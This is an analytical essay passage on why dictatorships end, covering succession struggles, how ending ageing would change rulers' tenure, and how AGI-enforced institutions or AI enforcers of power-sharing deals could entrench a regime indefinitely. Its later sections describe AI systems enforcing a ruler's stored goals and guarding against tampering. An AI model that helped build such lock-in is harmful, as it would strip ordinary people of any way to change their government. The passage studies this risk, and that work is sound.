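Even a ruler freed from his inner circle will grow old, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life. In extracts from his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he published on Econlib (2005), he asks whether such regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat. After Stalin died, his successors greatly reduced the killing in the Soviet Union, and after Mao died, his successors let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

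Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime can last only if it solves the problem of succession by producing new leaders who still believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, it must also expose future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. He therefore considers any technology that helps with succession a great danger.

Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account that Khrushchev and Deng won power because colleagues preferred their policies. Both were more open to reform than Stalin and Mao, but Torigian argues that they won through prestige, manipulation and coercion. Insiders regain power when a tyrant dies, but they may use it to install another. If Torigian is right, the relief that followed Stalin's and Mao's deaths depended partly on who happened to win the struggle for succession.

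Medicine might remove the problem by stopping rulers from ageing. Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used records of authoritarian leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's yearly risk of losing power. He found that without ageing, rulers would last only about four years longer than the present average of about twelve, because most fall to the people around them.

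This is reassuring only while the people around a ruler can still remove him. If we assume for simplicity that his yearly risk of losing office is constant, an average of twelve years in power implies a risk of 8.3 per cent a year, and Sandberg's figure of sixteen years without ageing implies 6.3 per cent. Excluding the ends of interim terms, insiders cause about 35 per cent of exits in Svolik's data, which would be 2.9 of the 8.3 percentage points.

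| What no longer threatens the ruler | Yearly risk of losing office | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 12 years |
| Ageing | 6.3% | 16 years |
| Removal by insiders | 5.4% | 18 years |
| Both | 3.3% | 30 years |

The calculation is crude, since it combines two datasets and doesn't account for ageing rulers attracting plots. But it shows that each change matters more when the other has already happened. Even after both changes, a ruler could still fall to an uprising, an election or a foreign attack, though the machines might also reduce the first two risks. An average is also a poor guide to the most extreme cases, and one regime that lasted for centuries could do more harm than many that lasted thirty years.

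A mortal ruler would still have to decide whom the machines will obey after him. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, a study of 258 post-war autocrats who were not monarchs, tested Tullock's idea that passing power to a son can suit both the ruler and the elite, who fear a struggle over the leadership. Where the regime had never chosen a ruler through a party, the elite accepted sons as heirs. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from it too.

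Machines programmed to transfer their obedience to a named heir could prevent a succession struggle, but they would also give the heir a reason to seize power early. Qatar's crown prince overthrew his father in 1995. If the ruler names nobody, his insiders will start preparing for a fight when he first falls ill.

Someone must also tell the machines when the ruler has died or can no longer govern. In 1987 Ben Ali needed a group of doctors to certify that Bourguiba was unfit, and with an automated army their certificate alone might have been enough to transfer control. A ruler could have the machines programmed to reject such certificates. But if he had a stroke, as Stalin did, they might get no orders while he lay unconscious, and his enemies could act in the meantime.

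### Regimes that outlive their rulers

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that a regime with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, might not need human successors. A ruler or group could store a detailed description of what it wanted, with enough copies to correct any errors. AI systems could then interpret and enforce that description, check one another for changes, and restore an earlier version of any system that stopped following it. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years unless an outside force stopped it.

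They argue that this would be technically possible, but don't claim that anyone is likely to do it. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, William MacAskill lists the first immortal beings and AGI-enforced institutions among developments that could have extremely lasting effects, though he is not very confident that they will happen.

A permanent regime of this kind would take away insiders' best remaining opportunity, because the ruler's death would leave no vacant office to fight over. But the ruler would have to build it while he was alive, when his allies could still object and he could not be sure who controlled the machines. An engineer who secretly altered the stored instructions could shape the regime for as long as it lasted.

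Foreign rivals might still end such a dictatorship. Hadshar observes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because other countries defeated or outperformed them, and that a single power ruling the whole world would face no such competition. Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger for much the same reason. On his blog, Bet On It, he quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He made this estimate, which he calls guesswork, long before today's AI.

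Hadshar adds that rival powers might not compete forever, because they could have AI systems enforce an agreement to divide the world's resources permanently. She is unsure whether this is technically possible. If it is, a ruler and his allies could use the same technology to solve their own commitment problem. They could give an AI system control of enough weapons to punish whichever side broke their agreement to share power, and ensure that neither side could change the system's instructions alone.

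An AI system that enforced a power-sharing agreement between a ruler and his allies would give dictatorship the independent enforcer it has always lacked. The allies would no longer need to threaten a coup over every suspicious dismissal, and the ruler would no longer have to fear one in a bad year. But he would give up his chance to rule alone, so he would probably agree only while his allies were strong enough to insist. The allies would also have to be able to check the system themselves. Ordinary people would have no part in the agreement and might find a regime without internal quarrels even harder to change.

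### When elite constraint ends, weakens or survives

The outcome depends on several conditions, which need not all point the same way.

| Condition | Constraint ends | Constraint weakens | Constraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power that would obey the ruler in a crisis | More than 1 − κ (four points in the example) | Rising, but still below 1 − κ | No higher than before, because insiders command many of the machines |
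| Who can change the machines' instructions | Only the ruler, who can check that nobody else has done so | A few people, who would have to act together | Any of several insiders |
| The allies' response to automation | They notice too late or cannot unite | They obtain a few vetoes | They remove him in time or secure lasting joint control |
| What happens when he falls ill or dies | The machines keep following his instructions | Control passes to an heir he chose | Insiders decide who takes over |

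The first three conditions must all favour a ruler for the constraint to end during his lifetime. If each independently had an even chance of favouring him, he would have about a 13 per cent chance of escaping his insiders. The fourth condition affects whether the insiders regain their power when he dies.

The three conditions are probably linked, however. An AI system far better than anyone else's could help the ruler build weapons, inspect them for hidden loyalties and find out which of his allies were talking to one another. If he had sole use of it, he might meet all three conditions at about the same time. If an insider controlled it, that person could use the same advantages to replace the ruler.
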